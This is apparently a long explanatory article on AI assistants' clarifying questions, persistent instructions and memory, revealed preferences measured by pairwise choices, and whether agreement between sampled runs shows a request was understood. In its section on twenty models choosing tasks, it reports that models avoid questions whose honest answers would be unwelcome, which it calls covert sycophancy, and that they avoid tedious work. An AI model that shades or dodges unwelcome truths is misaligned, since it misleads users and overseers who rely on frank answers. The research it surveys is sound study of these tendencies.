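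Extra questions can do harm even when the user has endless patience. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, agents questioned a simulated user before starting work. The study estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success and found that additional questions could waste the user's effort without improving the result, because any useful facts came with irrelevant or unusable ones.

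An agent can avoid some questions by checking the available material first. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests agents on freelance-style software jobs, instructs them to inspect the job description, existing code and attachments before they ask anything. They should preferably raise one topic per message and avoid opening with a generic questionnaire. The instructions also call existing code's behavior "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants next. This caution is useful because the coding agents in *Precedent or Intent?* readily followed existing code.

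The client in *SWE-Clar* is simulated too. Simulated people can show whether an answer helps the agent, but they don't get annoyed, stop reading or switch to another product. The decision rule's one-minute penalty is therefore the least certain of its three numbers, and it probably differs a lot between someone watching the screen and someone in a meeting.

### Turning a default into a recorded decision

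Even a good question becomes a nuisance if the assistant asks it in every new session. In *Which AI assistant?*, Vonk (2026) reports hearing the complaint "I have to explain who I am every single time." Vonk describes several remedies. An assistant can build a memory from earlier conversations. The user can write a standing instruction that is included in every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters for this on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. A project can have its own instructions and files. Coding agents can read similar instructions from a text file, often named AGENTS.md, that developers keep with the code.

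All of these work in much the same way. Bryson (2026) explains in *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* that the model itself has no memory, and the software around it stores text and supplies it again with later requests. A line such as "photo tools: Python, always make copies" therefore turns a default into an instruction. The assistant no longer has to guess in the next session, and the user can read, change or delete the line.

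Records also change which questions are worth asking. A one-minute question isn't worth asking just to prevent an expected loss of half a minute, but it is well worth asking if the answer also settles the choice for the next 20 sessions. Correcting a wrong guess would settle it for those sessions too, if the assistant records the correction.

In the ten-part booking system, a default with a probability of 0.9 gave all ten sessions the same time format in only 35% of projects. A shared file that specifies universal time should do much better. At the compliance rate that Yang and colleagues measured for a single requirement, all ten parts would follow the file in about 88% of projects. At GPT-4o's rate with 19 requirements, they would do so in only about 20%, though newer models should do better. So adding more instructions to the file can undo its benefit. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts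 for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their AGENTS.md files to avoid bloat.

A record can also stay in use after the reason for it has gone. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and the tool left it out for months. There was no error message, and a test of run-to-run stability would have found no fault. The only clue was that colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found.

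An assistant that writes its own memories may also mistake a single request for a lasting preference. Someone who asks for Go once, to match a colleague's program, may not want it again. According to KIberblick, under OpenAI's current Spec the model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Recording the reason for a request, as in "Go, to match the team's upload tool", would also help the assistant judge in later sessions whether it still applies.

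### When the decision to ask varies

Sampling also affects whether the assistant asks, as in the invented example of the customer-support agent. Suppose an assistant asks about the folders in only 60% of sessions. In the other 40% it guesses, and two in five of those guesses are wrong, so the user still loses half an hour in 16% of all sessions. A user who was asked on Monday may also leave Tuesday's request vague, expecting to be asked again.

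An average asking rate doesn't show whether an agent asks about the same requests in every run. An agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests, as the one in *CLEAT* did, might pick the same requests each time, so that two runs always agree on whether to ask. Or it might have an 85.6% chance of asking about each request in any given run, in which case two runs would agree only about 75% of the time (0.856² + 0.144²).

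If the assistant does apply the decision rule, its estimates needn't be exact. In the folder example, the expected loss is 12 times the loss from asking, so the assistant would still ask if it underestimated the expected loss by a factor of ten. Its decision is most likely to vary when the two losses are nearly equal, and a wrong decision then adds little loss. But errors in p, the chance of a mistake, and L, the loss from that mistake, multiply. If the assistant in the folder example puts both at a quarter of their true values, it underestimates the expected loss by a factor of 16 and wrongly stays silent. It also can't estimate the loss from a gap it never notices, though some methods look for gaps by sampling several answers and comparing them.

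Developers can also take part of the decision away from the main model. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) proposes a coding assistant in which a separate classifier judges whether a request is clear enough, and a second model writes questions only if it isn't. A classifier can give the same result for the same text every time, but the rule also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The software around the model can block a short list of actions, such as deleting files or sending money, until the user approves them. That check doesn't depend on sampling, but it covers only the dangers someone thought to list.

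Questions are far more disruptive during long tasks. Willison (2026) quotes a complaint from Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and asked it to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, the model stopped to ask which of two video files one of its own helper programs should write to, and Browne had no way of knowing. A question the user can't answer doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake, so it isn't worth asking.

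Even a good question may not be worth stopping for if nobody is there to answer it. Suppose an agent reaches the folder question at eight in the evening and the user returns at eight the next morning. If the agent stops, it loses 12 hours of work. If it guesses, it loses all 12 only if the guess is wrong, which has a 40% chance, and all the night's work depends on it. If only the agent's working time is at risk, guessing is better than stopping, whatever the odds. The agent should write down its guess where the user will see it first. This reasoning doesn't hold if a wrong guess could destroy the only copies of the pictures, because that loss could be much greater than one night's work.

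Many gaps only come to light once the work is under way, so to ask everything at the start, while the user is still there, the agent would need a long list of speculative questions, much like the generic questionnaire that the agents in *SWE-Clar* are told to avoid. It is better for the agent to send its question and carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. If those parts last until morning, the question again takes a minute of the user's time.

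## What repeated choices reveal about a model's preferences

Suppose an assistant names photos without ever asking what the user prefers. In 60 sessions out of 100 it puts dates in the names, and in the other 40 it puts places. This may mean that it slightly prefers dates. A *revealed preference* is a disposition inferred from what a model chooses and then does, as opposed to a *stated preference*, what it says it would choose. In this sense a preference is a pattern of behaviour, and a model can have one whether or not it experiences anything.

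If a model organizes holiday pictures by date in 60 sessions and by place in 40, it may treat the two options as nearly equal every time, with sampling deciding between them. It may instead be unsure about the user. It might choose dates for anyone who sorts pictures by time and places for anyone who sorts them by trip, without knowing which kind of person it is working for. Or its written reasoning might lead it to a firm choice in each session. In the 60 sessions it might write that cameras record the date, and in the other 40 that people remember holidays by where they went.

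A tester could partly separate these explanations by rerunning the model from a point late in its reasoning. If two firm lines of reasoning produce the split, the reruns should give the same choice nearly every time. If the model is nearly indifferent, they should split again, unless a chance remark in the reasoning has already settled the choice. The tester could also give places a trivial advantage, such as slightly shorter code. That should lead a nearly indifferent model to choose places, but it should have little effect on one that is trying not to disappoint a user who wants dates.

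An even split can also come from the order of the options rather than their content. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small Qwen3 model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could come in time. The model still chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases. Its answers depended on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. When the prompt gave no deadline, the same model's choices held when the order changed. A model can therefore have a stable preference on one question but choose by the order of the options on a closely related one.

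### Stable defaults that reflect no judgement

A choice that never varies is no easier to interpret than one that varies, because an option that is common in public code can become a model's default even if nothing in training compared it with the alternatives.

The older models that Twist and colleagues tested behaved much as this would predict. They used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. They used pandas, a long-established library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks, and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose following on GitHub was growing twice as fast. But Twist and colleagues doubt that frequency on GitHub fully explains the preference for Python, which became the language with the most contributors there only in 2024. They suspect that model developers favoured Python when they assembled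 the training data, or encouraged it in later training.

A perfectly stable default can also be very easy to displace. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned a task's identifier as a number in all 15 runs without earlier code to follow. It also named a true-or-false field "completed" instead of "is_completed" in all 15. On run-to-run stability the two defaults are equal. The researchers then added three related files and wrote the opposite choice into some of them:

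| Related files with the opposite choice | Runs that switched on identifiers | Runs that switched on field names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| One | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Three | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The field name was much harder to shift, which repeating the original request would never have shown. The file that held the example also mattered, since moving the single opposite identifier from one file to another cut the number of switches from ten to one.

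The instructions in this experiment told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, which explains some of the switching. In a further test on four open-source projects, the agents received no guidance on how to handle errors, but they still did it the way the neighbouring code did in all 945 working programs that the researchers could classify.

### From choices to scores

Researchers usually measure the strength of a preference by offering options in pairs and fitting a score to each. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

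P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B) / 400))

The scale here is *Elo*, which chess federations use to rate players. Equal scores give even odds, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

| Gap in Elo points | Chance of choosing the higher-scored option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |

The 60/40 split between dates and places is a gap of about 70 points. The gap describes the model's choices, and it fits equally well whether the model is nearly indifferent or unsure about the user. It also depends on the sampling temperature, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. If a single token settled the choice, halving the temperature would turn 60/40 into 69/31 and double the gap to about 140 points.

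The scoring model can be tested with three options. Suppose an assistant chooses Python over TypeScript 60% of the time and TypeScript over Go 60% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a gap of 70 points, so Python should be 140 points above Go, and the assistant should choose it over Go about 69% of the time. Now suppose instead that the assistant switches between two firm rankings. In 60% of sessions it ranks languages by how easily a beginner can run them, which puts Python first, then TypeScript, then Go. In the other 40% it ranks them by speed, which reverses the order. The first two percentages stay the same, but the assistant now chooses Python over Go only 60% of the time instead of 69%.

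*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had openly available models choose between every pair of items in four collections, two factual and the others made up of jokes and moral dilemmas. The study varied the order, wording and labels of the options, and found that several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one. A single score for each option can therefore hide strong but conflicting preferences across a model's runs.

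### Transitivity and cycles

Preferences are *transitive* if a model that chooses Python over TypeScript, and TypeScript over Go, also chooses Python over Go. If it chooses Go over Python instead, the three choices form a *cycle*. A cycle makes it impossible to rank the options, and it can be exploited. Someone with these preferences who would pay a penny for each swap to a preferred option could keep swapping forever, losing three pennies each time they returned to the option they started with. Economists call this a Dutch book.

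A cycle in a sample of choices doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are circular. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options. An assistant whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with gaps of 70 points between Python and TypeScript and between TypeScript and Go, would still produce a cycle about 22% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if the gaps were 600 points. Fewer cycles may therefore mean only that the preferences have become stronger.

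The absence of cycles also proves little by itself, because an assistant that always chose the language whose name came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle.

### Twenty models with a choice of work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two tasks in random order, named its choice on the first line and then started work on that task. Behavioural economists often use a similar design, in which people have to accept what they pick and so have a reason to choose honestly.

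In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. The researchers compared tedious and creative tasks at the same length of output, because a model that only avoided long answers would then choose the shorter version equally often for both. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

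Wang and colleagues call this *tedium aversion*, but a desire to avoid mistakes would produce the same choices. A model is more likely to misplace a word when sorting 160 words than 80, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nine categories held real questions from the website Quora. For the tenth, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that could have prompted such texts, such as what was so special about fungi. Nearly every model preferred this category to all the others, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, and requests for ethical judgements or product recommendations scored badly with all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means a model would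 choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

The researchers call the invented questions "leisure" to describe where the questions came from, without implying relaxation. They use "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Wang and colleagues also had the models label a larger set of questions by features such as style and risk, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points on average, enough that a question otherwise chosen half the time would be chosen about 14% of the time. Obscenity lowered the score by 463 points. The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. In ordinary use, though, an assistant receives one question at a time with no alternative, so this tendency could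 show up only in some other way, such as a vaguer answer.

The third experiment used work tasks from nine industries, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest. The models agreed with each other less about industries than about categories of question, with a typical rank correlation between two models of 0.53 compared with 0.79. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

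Many of these results have no obvious source in training. Companies train models to do tedious work because customers want it done, and nobody is known to have trained them to avoid property management. Wang and colleagues therefore call many of the preferences emergent. But they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't test where any preference came from.

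### Does coherence rise with capability?

On the Quora questions, the more capable models produced fewer cycles (correlation −0.67) and had stronger preferences (correlation 0.51). *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) had found the same trend in stated preferences. It presented 23 models with pairs of imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer, showing each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The paper concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense".

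They fitted a different formula, the *Thurstonian model*, in which each outcome has an average utility and a spread around it. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is the average, σ is the spread and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this lets a model be consistent about parrots and erratic about property rights.

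The two studies used very different questions, so the trend probably doesn't depend on one set of materials. Some of it may reflect the disappearance of a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in raw choices, which include the effects of any such tendency. For example, on the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first position by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. Because the order was random, its choices between tasks were also close to random.

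When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a position bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on the Quora questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from no trend in a sample of 13 models. They regard the full results as more representative, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair if the aim is to predict the model's behaviour, but a model that stops favouring the first option has become better at reading both options and has not necessarily acquired new values.

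### When the question creates the preference

Both studies made the models choose, and a forced choice can't record indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that models value lives in some countries above lives in others. It compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint let a model rate lives in two countries equally, with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries. The study concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

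*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The study then compared the models' stated rankings of the values with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete moral dilemmas. Excluding neutral answers from the stated rankings improved the match. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. The same models can therefore appear to follow their stated values or to be indifferent to them, depending on which answers researchers allow.

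Forced choice is less artificial when testing software defaults. An assistant writing the photo tool can't answer "equal preference", because it has to pick a language. A forced-choice test is therefore a reasonable way to predict which language it will use. Adding a neutral option can help show how easily that choice might change.

Stated principles are also poor guides to particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then put them in specific situations. Small changes of context often reversed the choice. GPT-4.1's probability of following a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the specific cases. But some of the changes alter what is at stake. In one variant, a self-driving car must kill two people, rather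 than one, to save five, and a person could reasonably answer the two cases differently. Wang and colleagues also object that the situations were hypothetical, so the models' answers were still statements about what they would do.

### The same choice from different preferences

A choice depends on both what the chooser believes and what it wants. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs from preferences in medical diagnosis. A model could declare a patient ill or healthy, or defer the decision.

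Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance that a patient is ill and treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm. If deferring is not an option, declaring the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and declaring them ill has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model declares them ill. Another model treats both errors as equally bad but puts the chance of illness at 60%. Its expected losses are 0.6 and 0.4, so it also declares the patient ill. Someone who saw only the diagnosis could not tell which model gave more weight to missing an illness.

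Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability of illness in one session and for a decision in another. From these answers they estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions. Between 61% and 82% of the decisions matched what those costs implied. That share rose to between 85% and 100% when the prompt included a probability. It was between 24% and 60% when the researchers instead used the costs that the models themselves reported.

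Wang and colleagues summarise this work as finding only moderate coherence, while Yamin and colleagues call the consistency "substantial but imperfect". Either description fits, but the figures need care because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a model that always does the same thing is easy to describe as consistent. When the prompt supplied a probability, the models also behaved as though deferring had become less desirable, so the prompt had changed their apparent preference as well as their belief.

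The choice between dates and places in the photo names raises the same problem. An assistant might choose dates because it prefers them, or because it believes most users do. A tester could ask it in a separate session what share of users would want each. If the assistant estimates that 60% would want dates, and it uses dates in about 60% of sessions, its choices may just reflect that estimate.

### Telling a preference from an artefact

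Each of the main checks catches a different imitation of a preference:

| Check | What should happen if the preference is real | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the options | The same option wins from either position | A habit of picking the first or second |
| Reword or relabel the options | The same option wins under any name | A reaction to particular words |
| Allow a neutral answer | The model still takes a side | A ranking that forced choice created |
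| Make the model do what it chose | The ranking stays the same | Answers that sound good but don't guide action |
| Add a third option | Cycles are no more common than the scores predict | Choices that no single ranking can explain |

An assistant that always chose the language whose name comes first alphabetically would pass most of these tests. It would pick Go over Python in either order, decline the neutral answer, write the program in Go, and never show a cycle in its preferences. Only relabelling the options, for instance by describing each language without naming it, would reveal the alphabetical rule.

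It also helps to vary how much one option offers while keeping the alternative fixed, as *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does. If a model prefers faster programs, its chance of choosing a language should rise steadily as the promised speed rises. If it reacts only to the word "fast", that chance would jump once and then stay level.

### From preferred tasks to default frameworks

The experiments by Wang and colleagues concern which task a model takes on, whereas an unrequested default is a choice about how to do a task the user has already set. A model's preference for explaining a concept over recommending a product doesn't show which web framework it would choose. Some evidence suggests that preferences don't generalize far from one kind of choice to another.

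Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted scores that predicted 94% of further choices. Then they set writing tasks as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries for outcomes it ranked low. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

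The models could do better, because their entries won 77% of comparisons when the prompt simply stressed how much good work mattered. So the scores predicted one kind of choice very well but had no detectable effect on another kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman note that earlier work by Slama and colleagues also had mixed results, with preferences predicting which donations models recommended and what they refused to do, but having little clear effect on how well they performed.

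Models' preferences seem to carry over better between similar situations. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move and occasional random choices, so that these wouldn't be mistaken for values. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, while estimates from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tests did not do so consistently.

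Coding defaults would probably follow the same pattern, and a model's behaviour on one request would predict its behaviour on similar requests better than its stated opinions do. In the study by Twist and colleagues, models rarely used the programming language they had ranked first.

A direct test of whether a model's unrequested choices reflect its preferences would start from a default whose frequency is known. When asked for a web server in Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the framework FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. A researcher could offer the model two versions of the same job in random order, one in each framework, and have it build the one it picks. If a preference between the two produced the original split, these picks should put FastAPI about 36 Elo points ahead of Flask. A gap near that size would support the idea that one disposition lies behind both results, while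 a gap of 600 points, or one that favoured Flask, would count against it.

The scores could match the model's default for one pair of frameworks by chance, so they would have to predict its defaults across many kinds of request. They would also have to predict those defaults better than a count of how often each framework appears in public code. Otherwise, frequency in the training data could explain both the choices and the defaults without any reference to preferences.

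Changing the preference and checking whether the default changes with it would provide stronger evidence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did something similar for patience. They added a set of numbers to a small model's internal activity, which raised the odds of its choosing a long-term option over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. If an intervention that made a model choose FastAPI jobs more often also made it use FastAPI more often in answers to open requests, the preference and the default would plausibly share a cause.

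If a model performs worse in a framework it would not have chosen, a user who overrides its default may get worse work without realizing it. Zhou and Ackerman's result gives some reason to doubt that preference alone would lower quality, but they varied the reward and kept the work the same. Comparing programs written in the two frameworks would not settle the question either, since a model may write worse Flask code just because it learned less about Flask.

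## Whether agreement between runs shows that a request was understood

An assistant may make the same choice in every session without preferring it, and it may also have misunderstood the request. Suppose that in ten sessions out of ten it names the photos by the date each was taken. The request may have left no other sensible reading, or the assistant may have made the same wrong guess every time, when the user wanted the date the file last changed.

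Several methods for checking language models treat agreement between runs as a good sign. They assume that a model given an ambiguous request many times will interpret it in different ways, as a group of people would. If so, agreement would suggest that the request was clear or the answer correct, and a developer could find unclear requests by comparing repeated runs.

### Voting on the answer

The simplest of these methods is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed for reasoning problems. The model solves the same problem many times with random sampling, and the most common final answer is selected. The hypothesis is that correct reasoning leads to the same final answer more often than mistaken reasoning does. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 solutions raised the accuracy of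 PaLM 540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems.

Voting can succeed even when most individual solutions are wrong. Suppose 30% of solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, each with 10% or less. With enough votes, the right answer will win. But if one tempting mistake accounts for 40%, it will beat the right answer, and adding votes makes that more certain.

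When a request is ambiguous, a majority vote across runs picks the most common interpretation of what the user meant. If an assistant names photos by date in 60% of runs and by place in 40%, a vote over 101 runs will choose dates about 98% of the time. The vote makes that choice nearly certain without adding any information about what this user wants.

### What disagreement can prove

For programs, disagreement can prove that something is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) shows that it sets a minimum on a model's error rate, even if nobody knows the correct output. The basic argument is short. If a task has one correct behaviour, two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be right. Let e be the share of the model's programs that are wrong and D the chance that two of them disagree. At least one of two disagreeing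 programs is wrong, and the chance of drawing a wrong program in two tries is at most 2e, so

e ≥ D / 2

If 30% of pairs disagree, at least 15% of the programs are wrong. In tests of 16 models, this kind of check caught about two-thirds of the incorrect programs without flagging any correct ones.

When every pair agrees, the formula gives only a lower bound of zero on the error rate. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the mistakes that can remain despite this agreement. They took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer each one 15 more times. If all the answers meant the same thing, they called the mistake self-consistent. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining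 mistakes may therefore be impossible to detect by comparing runs.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that scores how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. With one small Llama model and a set of science questions, the detector rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the mistake varied between runs, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the mistake was self-consistent. Using a second model helped, because different models rarely made the same mistakes. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the mistake on only 9.6% of the questions to which one Qwen model always gave the same wrong answer.

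### Asking when programs disagree

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between programs to decide when an assistant should ask the user a question. A model writes test inputs for the requested program, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several programs for the same request, and the system runs them all on those inputs. If the outputs are identical, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs that produced the same outputs and gives the model one from each group to work out what the request left open. The model then asks the user about that and writes a final program using the answers.

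Their example is "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't say whether the order should be ascending or descending. Given the list 3, 1, 2, some programs might return 1, 2, 3 and others 3, 2, 1, so the system would ask which order the user wants. If every program sorted in ascending order, the system wouldn't ask.

The system judged 140 of 427 short Python problems ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each of those. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. These people could see the benchmark's tests, including the expected outputs, which let them give more exact answers than many real users could.

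The method did much worse when *CONTRA* compared it with others on four newer models. On average, only 16.6% of its questions matched one the benchmark listed as necessary, and it asked 28.3% of the necessary ones. One reason for the needless questions is that two programs can differ because one has a bug, even when the request is clear.

*CONTRA* avoids some of this by deliberately creating the disagreement. For the sorting request, it would have the model write three programs for ascending order and three for descending order, then run all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question about order only if at least two programs in each set agree and the two sets give different results. A single bug is then unlikely to trigger a question, and the method tests the alternative even if the model would never have chosen it unprompted. But only 21.6% of the questions that passed this and the other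 checks were useful. Using the user's earlier answers to choose each question, or to stop asking, raised that share to 45.4%, but the final programs improved little. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the underspecified tasks with the full method and 64.0% with ClarifyGPT's.

### When every run makes the same guess

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three collections of programming tasks. MBPP has 378 short Python exercises, HumanEval has 164 slightly more detailed ones, and the sample from LiveCodeBench has 182 competition problems. Each collection also had underspecified versions, taken from earlier studies that Papadakis co-wrote. MBPP had three such versions. One made every task ambiguous, another left out a requirement, and the third added a contradiction.

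Each model wrote up to ten programs per task. Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the benchmark's test inputs, grouped those whose outputs matched on every input, and counted each group as one interpretation. They call it *semantic collapse* when all the programs fall into one group even though the request allows several interpretations.

With ten samples, this happened on 50% to 73% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. With 25 samples, it still happened on 24% to 62%. No finite sample can rule out an interpretation that the model rarely chooses.

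Underspecification made the programs more varied on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it nearly tripled the chance that two programs gave different outputs on a random test input. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, that chance averaged 15.8%, but all of the variation came from the 40% of tasks with more than one interpretation. Average variation can therefore rise even when comparing runs would not reveal the ambiguity in most requests.

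A single interpretation does no harm if it is the right one. On the original MBPP tasks, the programs agreed on a wrong answer about one time in ten. On the underspecified versions, they did so 23% to 55% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's figures show how little its agreement was worth on these tasks:

| Version of the MBPP tasks | All programs agree | All agree and are wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
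|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |

No program can satisfy a contradictory request, so the contradictory tasks are not underspecified in the sense of having several equally good answers. The first two rows are the fairer test, and in them, when runs agreed, they were wrong about half the time.

Agreement also depends on settings unrelated to the request. When Richter and Papadakis lowered GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of original MBPP tasks with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 10.3% to 15.1%.

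### The largest value in a mixed list

One of the original MBPP tasks asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed data types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. The task doesn't say how to compare them. For the list 3, 7.5, "pear", 5, the answer could be 7.5 (the largest number), 5 (the largest whole number), or "pear" if the function compares everything as text.

In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returns the largest number. The benchmark's tests required the largest integer, so every program was wrong. ClarifyGPT treats a request as clear when the programs match, so it would give the user this function without asking a question.

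The user might not notice for a long time, because the two interpretations usually give the same result. For the list 3, "pear", 5, both return 5. They differ only if the list contains a decimal larger than every integer in it. Comparing programs can also miss the difference, because two programs with different rules will fall into the same group unless some test input has such a decimal. In everyday use nobody has the benchmark's inputs, so a model has to invent its own. When Richter and Papadakis tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unanimous wrong answers rose slightly on most of the underspecified collections but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

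### What questions recovered

Richter and Papadakis then simulated conversations that followed ClarifyGPT's method. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs for each task. If the programs behaved differently, it asked a question, and a second model with access to the intended program answered as the user. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote new programs with the answer added to the request, and the conversation ended once all its programs behaved the same way.

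On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% without questions to 46.8% after one question and 51.3% after about four. That was still 24.5 points below its 75.8% on the original tasks. On the underspecified HumanEval tasks, which include examples of inputs and outputs, the rate rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, 1.2 points below its rate on the originals.

In 23% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer without asking anything, because all its programs already agreed. In roughly another 26%, it asked at least one question and still gave a wrong answer. The assistant can only ask about differences among the programs. In the mixed-list task, some programs might return nothing for an empty list while others report an error. The assistant would then ask about empty lists, but after the user answered, all the programs would still return the largest number.

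Every one of these failures ended in agreement because the conversation could end only when the programs matched. If a system keeps asking questions until its programs match, the match isn't evidence that it understood the request.

### Whose intention the tests record

These results are based on the assumption that the benchmark's tests match what the user intended, which is questionable. Many people who asked for the maximum value in a mixed list would want the largest number, so the models' interpretation is arguably better than the benchmark's. Some of the answers that failed the tests may therefore be good.

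*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) suggests that this can be common with database questions. The study examined 79 questions from the BIRD benchmark, chosen because each had two valid interpretations that gave different results. The benchmark accepts only one interpretation. Four current models scored 25% under its rules and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct. For example, when asked "Who is the tallest superhero?", all four returned both heroes who tie for tallest, but the benchmark accepts only an answer with one hero.

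This weakens the claim that agreeing runs are often wrong, but not the claim that they can hide an ambiguity. The user could have wanted the largest number or the largest integer, and nothing in the matching programs showed that there was a choice.

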